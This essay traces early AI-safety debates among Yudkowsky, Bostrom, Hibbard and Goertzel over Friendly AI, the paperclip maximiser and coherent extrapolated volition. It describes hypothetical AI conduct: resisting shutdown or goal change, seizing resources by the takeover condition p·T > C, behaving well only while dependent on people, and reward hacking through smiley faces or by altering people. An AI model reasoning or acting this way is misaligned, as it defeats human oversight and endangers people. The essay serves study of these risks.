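In January 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he now assumed Friendly AI by default, where he had once assumed objective morality. He explained the change at length that June in *Creating Friendly AI*. He still hoped for a machine with at least the moral sophistication of Martin Luther King, but he no longer thought intelligence alone would produce one.

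When people asked whether AIs would put their own goals before humanity's, Yudkowsky gave much the same answer he had given den Otter, that selfishness came from evolution. He thought it would no more appear by itself in a program than pizza would grow on palm trees. The same reasoning applies to kindness. He described his own altruism as a piece of mental complexity that he wanted to transfer to an AI. A programmer who left it out would presumably get a machine that neither hated people nor cared about them.

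### A goal the machine has to look for

Yudkowsky defined Friendliness as whatever people would recognise as benevolent. A Friendly AI does what a person asks as long as nobody else gets hurt, and it doesn't cause involuntary pain or death. When some people objected that all morality is relative, he answered that probably at least 95% of humanity would call it unfriendly to exterminate everyone to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. Anyone who raises that scenario as a difficulty expects the audience to find it horrible. AI designers therefore have a goal, though he admitted that whether they could achieve it was a separate question.

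Any description of benevolence that a programmer writes will contain mistakes, and a machine that wants to satisfy that exact description will resist anyone who tries to correct them. If the machine instead wants to satisfy whatever description is currently in its goal file, it can succeed by rewriting the file. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should treat Friendliness as something outside itself that it knows only imperfectly, and should treat what its programmers say as evidence about it. For example, if a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the machine's current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of being Friendly.

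This doubt gives the machine a reason to let people correct it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI is unsure which of two things Friendliness requires. It has an even chance of choosing correctly by itself and a 90% chance if it asks the programmers. It should therefore want to ask, and it should avoid anything that would stop it from learning more, including killing the programmers.

The scheme works only while the machine considers its programmers a reliable source. They can't earn its trust by telling it they are reliable, because liars would say the same. If it caught them lying about something basic, it might throw out nearly everything they had taught it, including the methods it used to check for lies. Yudkowsky called this a "philosophical crisis" and advised programmers never to overstate their confidence, let alone lie.

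Yudkowsky did not want to make a Friendly AI's goals unchangeable. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but his values gave him no reason to because it would have hurt people. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI with full access to its own goals to keep them friendly for the same reason.

### What remained of objective morality

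The discovery of an objective morality was another possible crisis. Yudkowsky did not rule out that one existed, and he wanted an AI that could cope either way. Until someone found it, the AI would behave much the same in either case, acting on what it had learned from people.

Yudkowsky also tried to give the machine a reason not to search alone. People tend to assume that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. An AI that accepted this rule would notice that all its purposes came from humans. If it decided that humans were wrong about everything, it would have to doubt its own goals and reasoning too, and would have nothing better to replace them with. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule undermines itself when pressed far enough, because human purposes trace back to chemicals that had none, and that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

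If there was no objective morality, the AI would fall back on what humans have in common. Yudkowsky imagined adding everyone's wishes together. Selfish wishes would be spread thinly because selfish people each favour somebody different, but altruistic wishes would point the same way and build up like the light in a laser. This is too hopeful, because prejudices that most people share would build up too. In 2004 he reworked the idea as coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

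This plan was much safer for people than relying on the argument Yudkowsky had abandoned, that a superintelligence would discover what is right and do it, whatever that meant for them. A machine that started out protecting people would at least continue until it learned something that led it to stop. But Yudkowsky did not rule this out. He wrote of objective morality, "I'll take that if I can get it", and he wanted an AI that could revise even the philosophy its programmers had given it.

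Yudkowsky explained in a footnote why he changed his mind. For a year or two he had acted entirely on the chance that an objective morality existed. Then he realised that even if it did, a mind might need particular starting content to find it, so an AI with an empty goal system might never get there, however intelligent it became. This changed his view of the engineering first, and his view of ethics followed. Once he had to ask what programmers should put into an AI, he found he could also ask what would be worth doing if objective morality was impossible.

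### Deciding that he was not ready

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a later and more painful break, which one of his readers dated to late 2002. He saw that for six years he had avoided changing his plans in response to what he learned. He told himself to stop and to say "I'm not ready."

Yudkowsky had come to understand that a person can do everything she is supposed to do and die anyway. Even if she can argue that her plan is the best one available, nature is, in his words, "still allowed to say 'So what?'" and kill her. His early case for building a superintelligence had been this kind of argument. By June 2006 he could not think of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he still considered correct, except perhaps a standard result in probability theory, though he thought some of its criticisms of other people's methods had held up.

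Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in a comment on the 2008 essay that Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first if he insisted on solving Friendliness before building anything. Legg argued that Yudkowsky's small group was competing with many others while attempting a harder problem with fewer methods, and that if it came second, its work would probably not affect the future. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness could not be added to a finished machine, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led somewhere good. Legg was right about who would lead the field, since large companies have built the most capable systems. But this doesn't answer Nesov, because a company that gets there first can still build a machine that kills everyone.

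### Bostrom's paperclips

Yudkowsky had tied much of his discussion to a design that he soon gave up, but Bostrom described the danger without relying on any design. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed events that could annihilate intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. Bostrom ranked the sudden disasters very roughly by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might unknowingly be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no separate figure for superintelligence.

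Bostrom's classification contains a value judgement. He defined these sudden disasters as ones in which intelligent life from Earth goes extinct, yet he counted the giant calculator among them, even though it is intelligent, comes from Earth and survives. Moravec might have called it one of humanity's children. Bostrom evidently did not think that a mind devoted to one piece of arithmetic could take humanity's place.

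The following year, Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) used paperclips instead of mathematics as its example. A machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom thought this could result from a well-meaning team making a big mistake in designing the machine's goals. He called the goal completely arbitrary, which makes the example useful because few readers would expect a wise mind to come to value paperclips.

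Bostrom also explained why the machine would not change its goal. If it came to love people, it would make fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change itself in that way. For the same reason, a kind machine would stay kind, as in Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi. If Bostrom is right, arbitrary goals would survive many redesigns, whereas Yudkowsky had expected in 1998 that they would wear away. Bostrom allowed that his reasoning might not apply to human beings, whose desires compete and who may have no top goal. He recommended giving a superintelligence a clearly identified top goal so that the reasoning would apply to it.

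Bostrom still concluded that people should build a superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought somebody would build one sooner or later, and that it could then protect people from nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology could not protect them from a superintelligence. He did not say how much people should slow down to take that care.

### From a goal to an extinction

Nine years later, *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) divided the argument into two claims. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The instrumental convergence thesis, which extends den Otter's point about survival, is that some means help with almost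 any final goal. Bostrom listed surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He credited the pioneering work on this idea to Stephen Omohundro, who had written about "basic drives" in AI systems.

Neither thesis mentions human deaths, but one of Bostrom's examples can illustrate how they might follow. In it, a superintelligence's only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi.

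1. More computers would give it more digits, so it wants matter and energy.
2. If somebody switched it off or changed its goal, it would get fewer digits, so it wants to prevent both.
3. People consist of usable matter and live on a planet full of it, and some of them might try to switch the machine off.
4. The machine would therefore get more digits by killing them than by leaving them alone.
5. Nothing in its goal counts against killing them, so it does.

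The machine never resents people. It may know exactly how much they want to live, but it would use that knowledge only to predict what they will do.

The fourth step depends on how powerful the machine is and how much it wants. Let C be what it expects to gain by cooperating with people, T what it would gain by taking over, and p the chance that a takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, it should attack when

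p · T > C

Suppose the machine wants as many digits as possible, and that cooperation would yield 10¹⁵ digits and a takeover 10²⁰. It should attack if its chance of winning is more than 1 in 100,000, so even a fairly weak machine has reason to try. Now suppose it wants only a trillion digits and is 99% sure of getting them by cooperating. It should then attack only if it is more than 99% sure of winning.

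Bostrom doubted that a modest goal would make a machine safe. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them correctly, so it may keep acquiring resources to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but is still worth doing if the machine has no better use for its resources. This reasoning assumes that the machine aims for the highest possible chance of success. A machine that aimed only for a 99.9% chance would have no reason to keep checking once it reached that level.

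Bostrom made his boldest claims about a "singleton", here a superintelligence without serious rivals. He admitted that nobody fully understood how the reasoning would change if a superintelligence suspected that others existed. It might behave well because it feared them, but this would protect people only if one of the others cared what happened to people.

The machine must also have no use for people. While it needs them to run power stations and make computer chips, killing them would stop it from producing the digits. Bostrom thought such a machine might serve people faithfully as long as this was the best way to pursue its goal. When it found a better way, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Good behaviour while a machine still depends on people is therefore weak evidence that it cares about them.

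Finally, the argument works only if the machine has almost no concern for people, because people need very little. The Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. A machine willing to give up even a billionth of the available energy for humanity's sake could leave the Earth its daylight and take the rest. Sparing people would mean giving up somewhat more than this, since the machine would start out on Earth and the survivors might build a rival. But a small amount of real concern could still be enough to save everybody.

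The orthogonality thesis shows at most that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and a benevolent one is possible too. To explain why we should expect indifference by default, Bostrom added that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if somebody has to write the goal in code, since a short program can calculate pi and nobody knows how to write a program that defines a good life. It is less obvious if the machine can learn what people value from examples, and somebody had already proposed building a machine that way.

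### Hibbard's smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, who worked on scientific visualisation at the University of Wisconsin, wanted to govern machines by emotions instead of laws. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws such as Isaac Asimov's fictional ban on robots harming people are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent lawyer searching them for loopholes. He wanted machines to love everyone. Simple programs would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more powerful machines as their source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it.

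Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and attends to whichever needs her most. He wanted the machines to have no interests of their own. Like Joy, he thought them dangerous, but he didn't believe voters would ban machines that promised wealth without work. He expected them to support a law requiring the machines to love people, much as they support safety rules for cars.

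Yudkowsky thought the plan would kill everyone. In a May 2003 message, which Hibbard quoted in his answer, he wrote that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine as well as happy people would. By 2006, in a draft book chapter, he had replaced the mannequins with molecular pictures of smiley faces covering the galaxy. One quintillion of these would outnumber the 6.5 billion people then alive by about 150 million to one. He argued that the plan would appear to work at first, because an early machine couldn't make such pictures and so nobody would get the chance to correct it for liking them. Once it could make them, its makers' frowns would count for almost nothing against so many smiles.

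Hibbard objected that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would never mistake a smiley face for a person. Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is easy, but deciding which one counts as a good example takes a rule that the things themselves don't contain. He illustrated this with an old and possibly apocryphal story about an army program that learned to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks happened to show cloudy days, and the program had learned to detect clouds. He said a program the size of a planet would have failed in the same way with the same photographs.

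He also made up a small example in which programmers train a machine by marking three human smiles as good and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad. The machine later encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The rules "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen training examples, but they disagree about the smiley faces. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the eighteen new things into good and bad, and the training set strictly rules out none of them. Every learning program has to prefer some rules to others, and greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will prefer the one its makers had in mind.

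Hibbard answered three days later that people face the same difficulty and overcome it. He argued that people agree almost unanimously about what a human being is, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if its makers rewarded it for doing so. He had already adopted a design of this kind in 2004, in which the machine continually learns to recognise people and their happiness. He called Yudkowsky's scenario inconsistent because the machine was clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which rewards shape behaviour, with a particular kind of neural network.

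Hibbard was right that the machine would know the difference between a smiley face and a happy person, which today's AI models can explain. But knowing the difference helps only if the reward depends on it. A student who finds a mistake in the answer key may still give the wrong answer, because the wrong answer earns the mark. A machine with a hard-wired recogniser would be in the same position, which is a good reason to prefer Hibbard's later design. Yudkowsky objected to that design too, arguing that a machine that wants people to agree with it could build molecular loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!"

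Hibbard also suggested repairs, such as counting everybody who dies as maximally unhappy, so that the machine would gain nothing by killing miserable people. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The comparison was rude, but each repair did address only a failure that somebody had already thought of. Yudkowsky continued to use Hibbard's 2001 proposal as a warning in *Magical Categories*, where he insisted that it was not a straw man, since a peer-reviewed journal had published it.

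Six years after the exchange, Hibbard admitted to a different mistake in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012). A machine built to give people long-term satisfaction could change them so that they were easier to satisfy. He said this made the smiley-face argument moot, but the two failures are closely related, because in both the machine finds an easier way to earn its reward than making people happy as they are. Hibbard's machine keeps people alive but alters them, whereas Yudkowsky's replaces them with pictures.

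### Whether a clever mind could fail to care

Moral realists, who believe in objective morality, can accept that a machine might make paperclips very efficiently and still deny that it would be superintelligent. If agony is bad regardless of what anyone wants, then a mind that doesn't see this is missing an important fact about the world. Fully understanding agony may also involve having some reason to prevent it. Realists can appeal to the definition of superintelligence in Bostrom's paperclip paper, which requires it to surpass people in practically every field, including "general wisdom". Bostrom also wrote there that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people can, to the extent that ethical questions have correct answers.

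In 2012 Bostrom answered without denying that there are moral facts. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan brilliantly. A machine might likewise plan brilliantly while lacking whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp moral facts, or it might grasp them but have another desire strong enough to override them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that Bostrom relies on final goals that are both stable and overwhelming, and that he supposes only that a machine could have them.

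Moral realism alone can't keep anybody safe. If only wise minds care about people, a machine that plans very well but lacks wisdom can still kill them. Realists have a better argument about how likely indifference is. Most logically possible minds may well be indifferent to humanity, but companies won't pick one at random. They want machines that understand people, and such machines may pick up some human concerns along with that understanding.

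### The dispute today

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument no longer depended on a programmer specifying the wrong goal. Companies now train an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, so nobody chooses its goals directly or can reliably identify them afterwards. The book compares this process with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them enjoying artificial sweeteners, which have almost no nutritional value. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have equally odd preferences, and they argue that keeping people alive and happy is very unlikely to be the best way to satisfy them. They want governments to halt the development of superintelligence worldwide.

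People's taste for artificial sweeteners is good evidence that training for one thing can produce a desire for another. But evolution also produced people who love their children and are kind to strangers, so the desires such a process produces need not be wholly unrelated to what it trained for. It is very hard to say how much concern for humans would survive in a machine, and this matters a great deal if a small amount is enough to spare the Earth.

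Max More argued against Yudkowsky in a debate that the press reported in January 2026. He said that advanced AI could be the best chance of defeating ageing, which will otherwise kill everyone now alive, and that a worldwide halt might push governments towards authoritarian control. In 2001, Yudkowsky had himself given the number of people who die every day as a main reason for the Singularity. A permanent halt could indeed deprive billions of people of the lives they might have had. But More's objections don't make an indifferent machine less likely, and someone who expects one would still want a halt, because ageing at least leaves later generations alive.

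A writer for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) made a related complaint, calling Bostrom's approach un-transhumanist because he treats radical change as a threat and never as an opportunity. The writer also thought a catastrophe was much more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. That is true of climate change, the writer's example, but a superintelligence could seek out the survivors.

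Current AI models offer some evidence about whether values converge as minds become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single ranking could explain each model's choices. The more capable models chose more consistently, and their rankings were more alike. The models had learned from much the same text, which could explain this agreement as well as moral realism could. Some of the values were also unattractive. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries far more than lives in others.

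A model's answers may also be a poor guide to what it will do. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model often judged an act harmful when asked about it but did it anyway. One case like this can show that a capable system may act against its own moral judgement, but not how often such systems do so.

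## Goertzel and Yudkowsky in 2004: whose values a superintelligence should serve

Once Yudkowsky stopped expecting a superintelligence to find out for itself what was right, somebody had to decide what it should value. Goertzel and Yudkowsky, both regulars on SL4, published answers in 2004. On 17 February, Goertzel (2004) asked in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* how people could give the universe a good long-term future. In May, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the machine should do what human beings would want if they knew more and thought better. Goertzel was willing to rank something above the survival of humanity, while Yudkowsky wanted to leave even that decision to humanity.

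### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel took the word "Transcension" from a Damien Broderick novel and used it for any technological change that fundamentally alters the nature of life and mind, however long the change takes. He expected AI to drive the change and asked what values should guide the universe afterwards.

Goertzel first considered having a superintelligence maximise happiness, but the best future might then be a single wave of ecstasy with no minds or societies left in it. So he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He saw that a machine with only these two goals would have little reason to keep people, who are far from maximally happy and are "basically begging to be transcended". It might painlessly destroy them and replace them with better minds. He therefore added choice and called the result Voluntary Joyous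 Growth: "Maximize happiness, growth and choice".

Goertzel wrote that the machine would have to weigh joy, growth and choice against one another, and that free choice for all beings was not "an absolute commandment". When two beings wanted incompatible things, he thought it should side with the one whose choice would lead to more joy and growth. He also considered putting choice first and using joy and growth only to settle conflicts, but he liked this less because everyone might then retreat into private video games and refuse to grow for all eternity.

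Goertzel said he had "a very strong personal bias" in favour of human survival and would never act against his own species, but he did not know whether it was best, in a general sense, that humanity should survive. He thought that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was "a lot more important" than whether the human race lasted for millions of years. In a 2002 essay, he had already said that he wanted future AIs to hold general values that went "beyond my attachment to my own species".

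He also described a "Tao of Speciecide", in which a species recognises that its time has come and chooses to end itself gracefully. He admitted he was being "intentionally outrageous" and said he did not want humanity to do this. He raised the idea because he thought other transhumanists put too much emphasis on preserving humanity.

### Why Goertzel would not build in human-centred goals

Goertzel objected to human-centred goals mainly because he thought they would not last. He expected a machine that rewrote itself many times to lose specific rules such as "Don't kill humans". He thought it would also lose humaneness, Yudkowsky's term for the qualities people wish they had, because these formed a "big messy habit-network". He thought a short, abstract principle was more likely to survive, particularly if it matched what he called an attractor, a pattern that many different systems tend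 to settle into. He described this as a strong intuition and hoped to test it on simple self-modifying AIs.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 1998. Bostrom replied that a machine has reason to preserve whatever goals it starts with, which applies to specific goals as well as abstract ones. Voluntary Joyous Growth is also less simple than it looks, since Goertzel himself called choice "just as much a can of worms" as happiness.

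Goertzel also doubted that human ideals were good enough. Most people think belief in God is an important part of being human, but he considered it ethically undesirable and felt responsible for keeping it out of any AI. He acknowledged that it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" to judge most of humanity wrong, but replied that most people had accepted slavery at many points in history. That history is a good reason not to fix people's present opinions in a machine forever, though it should also make a programmer less confident about his own opinions.

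Goertzel's last argument was that Friendly AI goes against the nature of the universe, in which the old gives way to the new. But a pattern can be common in nature without being good. Parasites have evolved many times, for example, but that is no reason for a superintelligence to encourage them.

### The steward and the global brain

Goertzel's practical plan gave people more say than his principle did. He wanted researchers to study moderately intelligent AIs first, then explain their findings to as many people as possible. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, they should build a "Singularity Steward", an AI somewhat smarter than people that would keep the human condition roughly as it is. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technology, and might have to scan people's brains for thoughts about self-modifying AI. Goertzel, who also called it "AI Big Brother", found it unappealing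 but thought it might turn out to be the best option.

Goertzel thought the steward should be a "global brain", a system that collects the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combines them into deeper ones and feeds these back to people. It would promote Voluntary Joyous Growth and prevent a premature Transcension. It would need the agreement of the vast majority of human beings before moving towards a Transcension.

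That safeguard exists only if somebody builds the steward. If the dangers looked acceptable, Goertzel wanted people to create more powerful AIs "as fast as possible". He thought the project would win more support if everyone could go on living on Earth as before, but he doubted anyone could guarantee this. The builders could lie about it or go ahead against most people's will, but he chose to persuade people to accept the risk.

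### From life, truth and joy to freedom

Yudkowsky had once held a view much closer to Goertzel's. In June 2002, answering questions from an SL4 member called Anand, he recalled that he had previously based morality on "an appreciation of life, truth, and joy". He had then asked whether everyone had to value these things, and concluded that people could legitimately disagree unless there was an objective morality. If somebody said "I want to die", that person's opinion therefore overrode the value that Yudkowsky placed on life. He came to see freedom as the central good, and life, truth and joy as things that people should be free to value.

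Another of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the programmers would be acting on behalf of all humanity, and he thought it would be deeply immoral for them to steal the Singularity by giving the AI their own morals. Under his "Law of Programmer Symmetry," they should use only a method they would be comfortable seeing a different team use. In September, he gave the example that an AI might learn something about human minds from his fondness for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, but that fondness should never become part of its basic values.

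In the June message he leaned "slightly away" from an AI that cared only about people's choices, towards one that respected freedom but also had its own idea of what was good. Some people reject freedom as the highest value, so a programmer who builds it in still makes a moral choice for them. By 2004 Yudkowsky was trying to leave that choice to humanity too.

### How coherent extrapolated volition works

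Yudkowsky explained the idea with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", as Yudkowsky used the word, is box B, because he would ask for that if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition makes this kind of correction for everybody at once. It goes roughly like this:

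1. The AI models the minds of the people now alive, in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. It estimates how far to trust each prediction. Yudkowsky called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to people as they are now.
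4. It looks for wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose.
5. It acts on those wishes and leaves other matters open.

The third condition in step 2 matters a lot. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve. He says he wants to protect other people, but his real motive is hatred of Steve, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI predicts that a Fred without hatred would be horrified by the killing, so it does not count the murder as part of his volition.

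Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. The AI would use it to work out what code humanity would want it to run, and might then replace itself with something quite different or shut itself down. On 12 June 2004, he told Michael Roy Ames on SL4 that the AI should determine what extrapolated humanity would decide, which is a broader question than what humanity would want. He warned that a machine that only tried to satisfy human wants might alter people to make them easier to satisfy, a problem Hibbard found in his own proposal in 2012.

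### What happens when wishes conflict

When people's wishes would cancel out, the AI mostly does nothing. Yudkowsky did not intend a simple majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

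Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky decided they might make it too hard to correct the programmers' mistakes. He thought a large enough majority might need the power to rewrite the whole scheme. He left the rules in the essay but treated them mainly as something humanity might adopt later.

This makes it harder to protect minorities. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be kind, however far the AI extrapolated. The other 80% might vote to exclude them, and might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent minds. Christian Rovner was uncomfortable that the design did not rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that he could not write in a bill of rights without taking over the world, and that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

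Yudkowsky would allow at most a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try another definition of what humanity wants, but he thought that anyone who needed more than three attempts was incompetent. A Last Judge could prevent a disaster, but the outcome would then depend on one person's judgement. Yudkowsky expected even a good future to contain something that would horrify people today, so the judge would also have to tell moral progress from catastrophe.

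### One case for both proposals

Suppose a superintelligence can either leave people alone or use their matter and energy to create far more joy and growth elsewhere. Goertzel considered almost exactly this case. He wrote that the machine would still respect the choices of individual humans, which would be "figured into the equation". But if human choices are only one factor, other factors can outweigh them.

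Let w be the weight the machine gives to choice, and 1 − w the weight it gives to joy and growth together. Say that keeping people scores 1 for choice and 1 for joy and growth, while replacing them against their will scores 0 for choice and k for joy and growth. The machine keeps people only if

1 > (1 − w) · k

If joy, growth and choice all have equal weight, w is 1/3, and replacement wins once k is above 1.5. If choice has 90% of the weight, replacement wins once k is above 10. Goertzel gave no weights, but a large enough gain in joy and growth will outweigh the refusal of everyone on Earth unless choice has all the weight. The sum also leaves out the new minds' choices, and counting them would make the result worse for people.

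Goertzel wrote that his principle does not favour extinguishing beings "without their permission", and he may have meant this as a firmer protection than the equation provides. He also hoped that a machine would never have to choose between growth and preserving what sentient beings cared about, because it could build elsewhere in a very large universe. It would face that choice only if the universe became "full", and then he would side with growth. But a machine maximising joy and growth would have a use for the Earth's matter long before the universe was full.

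Under Yudkowsky's proposal, joy outside humanity counts only to the extent that people would care about it. The minds that might replace humanity have no say, because the AI starts from the people alive today. Nearly all of them want to go on living, and Yudkowsky listed that wish among those the AI would consider. His original rules also required very wide agreement before the AI did anything as drastic as replacing humanity.

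But Yudkowsky did not forbid it. If people would agree to make way once they knew more and thought faster, the AI could act on that agreement even while the actual people were still protesting. He saw the danger of humans doing this to one another, and wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition "when Fred himself protests", but he thought different precautions applied to machines. One of the possible future shocks he mentioned was that everyone might be uploaded "whether they like it or not".

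| What people want | Voluntary Joyous Growth | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| They want to stay, and would still want to if they knew more | Their choice counts, but enough joy and growth elsewhere could outweigh it | They stay |
| They freely agree to make way | They make way | They make way only if they would still agree after learning more |
| They refuse now, but would agree if they knew more | Their refusal counts, but it could be outweighed | The AI might replace them, though the "distance" counts against it |
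| Most agree and a few refuse | The few could lose | The few could lose, unless their objections are strong enough to block the rest |

Neither proposal gives a single person a veto. Goertzel comes closer to respecting what people actually say, but he lets the machine override it. In Yudkowsky's scheme, no amount of joy elsewhere can outweigh what humanity would decide, but the machine has to predict that decision.

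### Objections and replies

Announcing his essay in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, Yudkowsky (2004) joked that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would "assume the entire human species is okay with this". Members of SL4 could argue about what sort of world the procedure would produce only if they had donated to the Singularity Institute, with $10 buying 48 hours of discussion and $1,000 buying a pass until the Singularity. They could still point out problems for free.

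In his essay, Yudkowsky raised a strong objection to proposals like Goertzel's, without naming Goertzel. He complained that people kept offering "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI without asking what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a machine that knew about only ten of them would override the rest. For example, it might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Goertzel proposed only three principles. He hoped a broad group of people would choose them, and he wanted experiments first, but he described no way for people to change them after the machine became a superintelligence.

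Goertzel had anticipated part of the opposite objection, that human wishes are too narrow to guide the universe. Yudkowsky's AI would work out what people would want if they were wiser, to avoid acting on their present delusions, and Goertzel argued that "wiser" needs a standard from outside humanity. Samantha Atkins raised a similar problem when she suggested that the best vision of the future might belong to a rare individual or a small group. She had never trusted majorities much. In May 2003, when another member wanted to rely on the general public, she had replied that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map.

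Yudkowsky replied to Atkins that a machine can find out what counts as wiser only by looking at the people who make such judgements. It can give them more facts and more time to think, then ask them what wisdom is, and repeat the process. This avoids obvious circularity, but people who start with different ideas of wisdom might end up disagreeing more.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought that extrapolated wishes would probably never converge. He argued that nobody can predict a single future for humanity, only a range of possible ones, and that one set of wishes might not fit them all. The AI would then decline to act, as Yudkowsky intended, but Hibbard pointed out that this would not stop other groups from building a superintelligence by other means. The objection is serious because Yudkowsky considered failing safely a virtue of the design, yet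 it would protect people only from his own machine, and they would still need another defence against a dangerous one built by somebody else.

Before the essay appeared, an SL4 member who signed as "mq" had mocked the idea of leaving matters to humanity. Yudkowsky had described waiting for humans to grow up and make of themselves what they could, and mq replied that they would grow up and "blow themselves up on their own". That reply is unfair to the full proposal, in which the AI gives humanity what Yudkowsky called emergency first aid. But the AI can give that aid only if people's wishes agree enough.

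In August 2005 Goertzel responded to Yudkowsky's proposal in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (Goertzel 2005). He supposed that improved minds settle into a small number of outlooks, and that a person's circumstances largely determine which one she reaches. The AI might then pick the outlook that most people would reach in most circumstances. Goertzel was uncomfortable with that, and he thought a Last Judge who could say only yes or no was too crude a remedy.

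Goertzel suggested building a machine that predicts humanity's wishes and letting living people study its predictions. A second machine would then predict people's wishes after they had done so, and so on until successive machines largely agreed for several rounds. Goertzel liked this because it involved the living human race in deciding its own fate. It would give people more chances to object, but the results might also converge because people had learned to repeat what the machine told them. Yudkowsky had worried about this in 2004, when he imagined people consulting their volition so often that it replied, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." Goertzel offered the scheme mainly for amusement, and thought an accurate predictor of human wishes would be much harder to build than a superhuman AI.

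### What they have said since

Goertzel later moved some way towards Yudkowsky's approach. In *Coherent aggregated volition*, Goertzel (2010) proposed deriving an AI's goals from what people actually want, without predicting what they would want if they improved. The AI would look for a logically consistent and reasonably compact set of goals. It could not overrule people based on what wiser versions of them would want, but it would inherit more of their present mistakes, and Goertzel had objected to human ideals in 2004 because of such mistakes. Consistency would remove only the mistakes that conflicted with something else people wanted.

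Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, restated joy, growth and choice as human joy, human growth and respect for human choice. A machine that counts only human joy gains nothing by replacing people with happier minds, so this change largely removes the problem in the test case. They still thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee that an advanced AI would be friendly to humans. *Goertzel on Friendly AI* quotes him as calling friendliness to humans "rather nebulous and difficult to pin down" and doubting that a provably safe AI was feasible.

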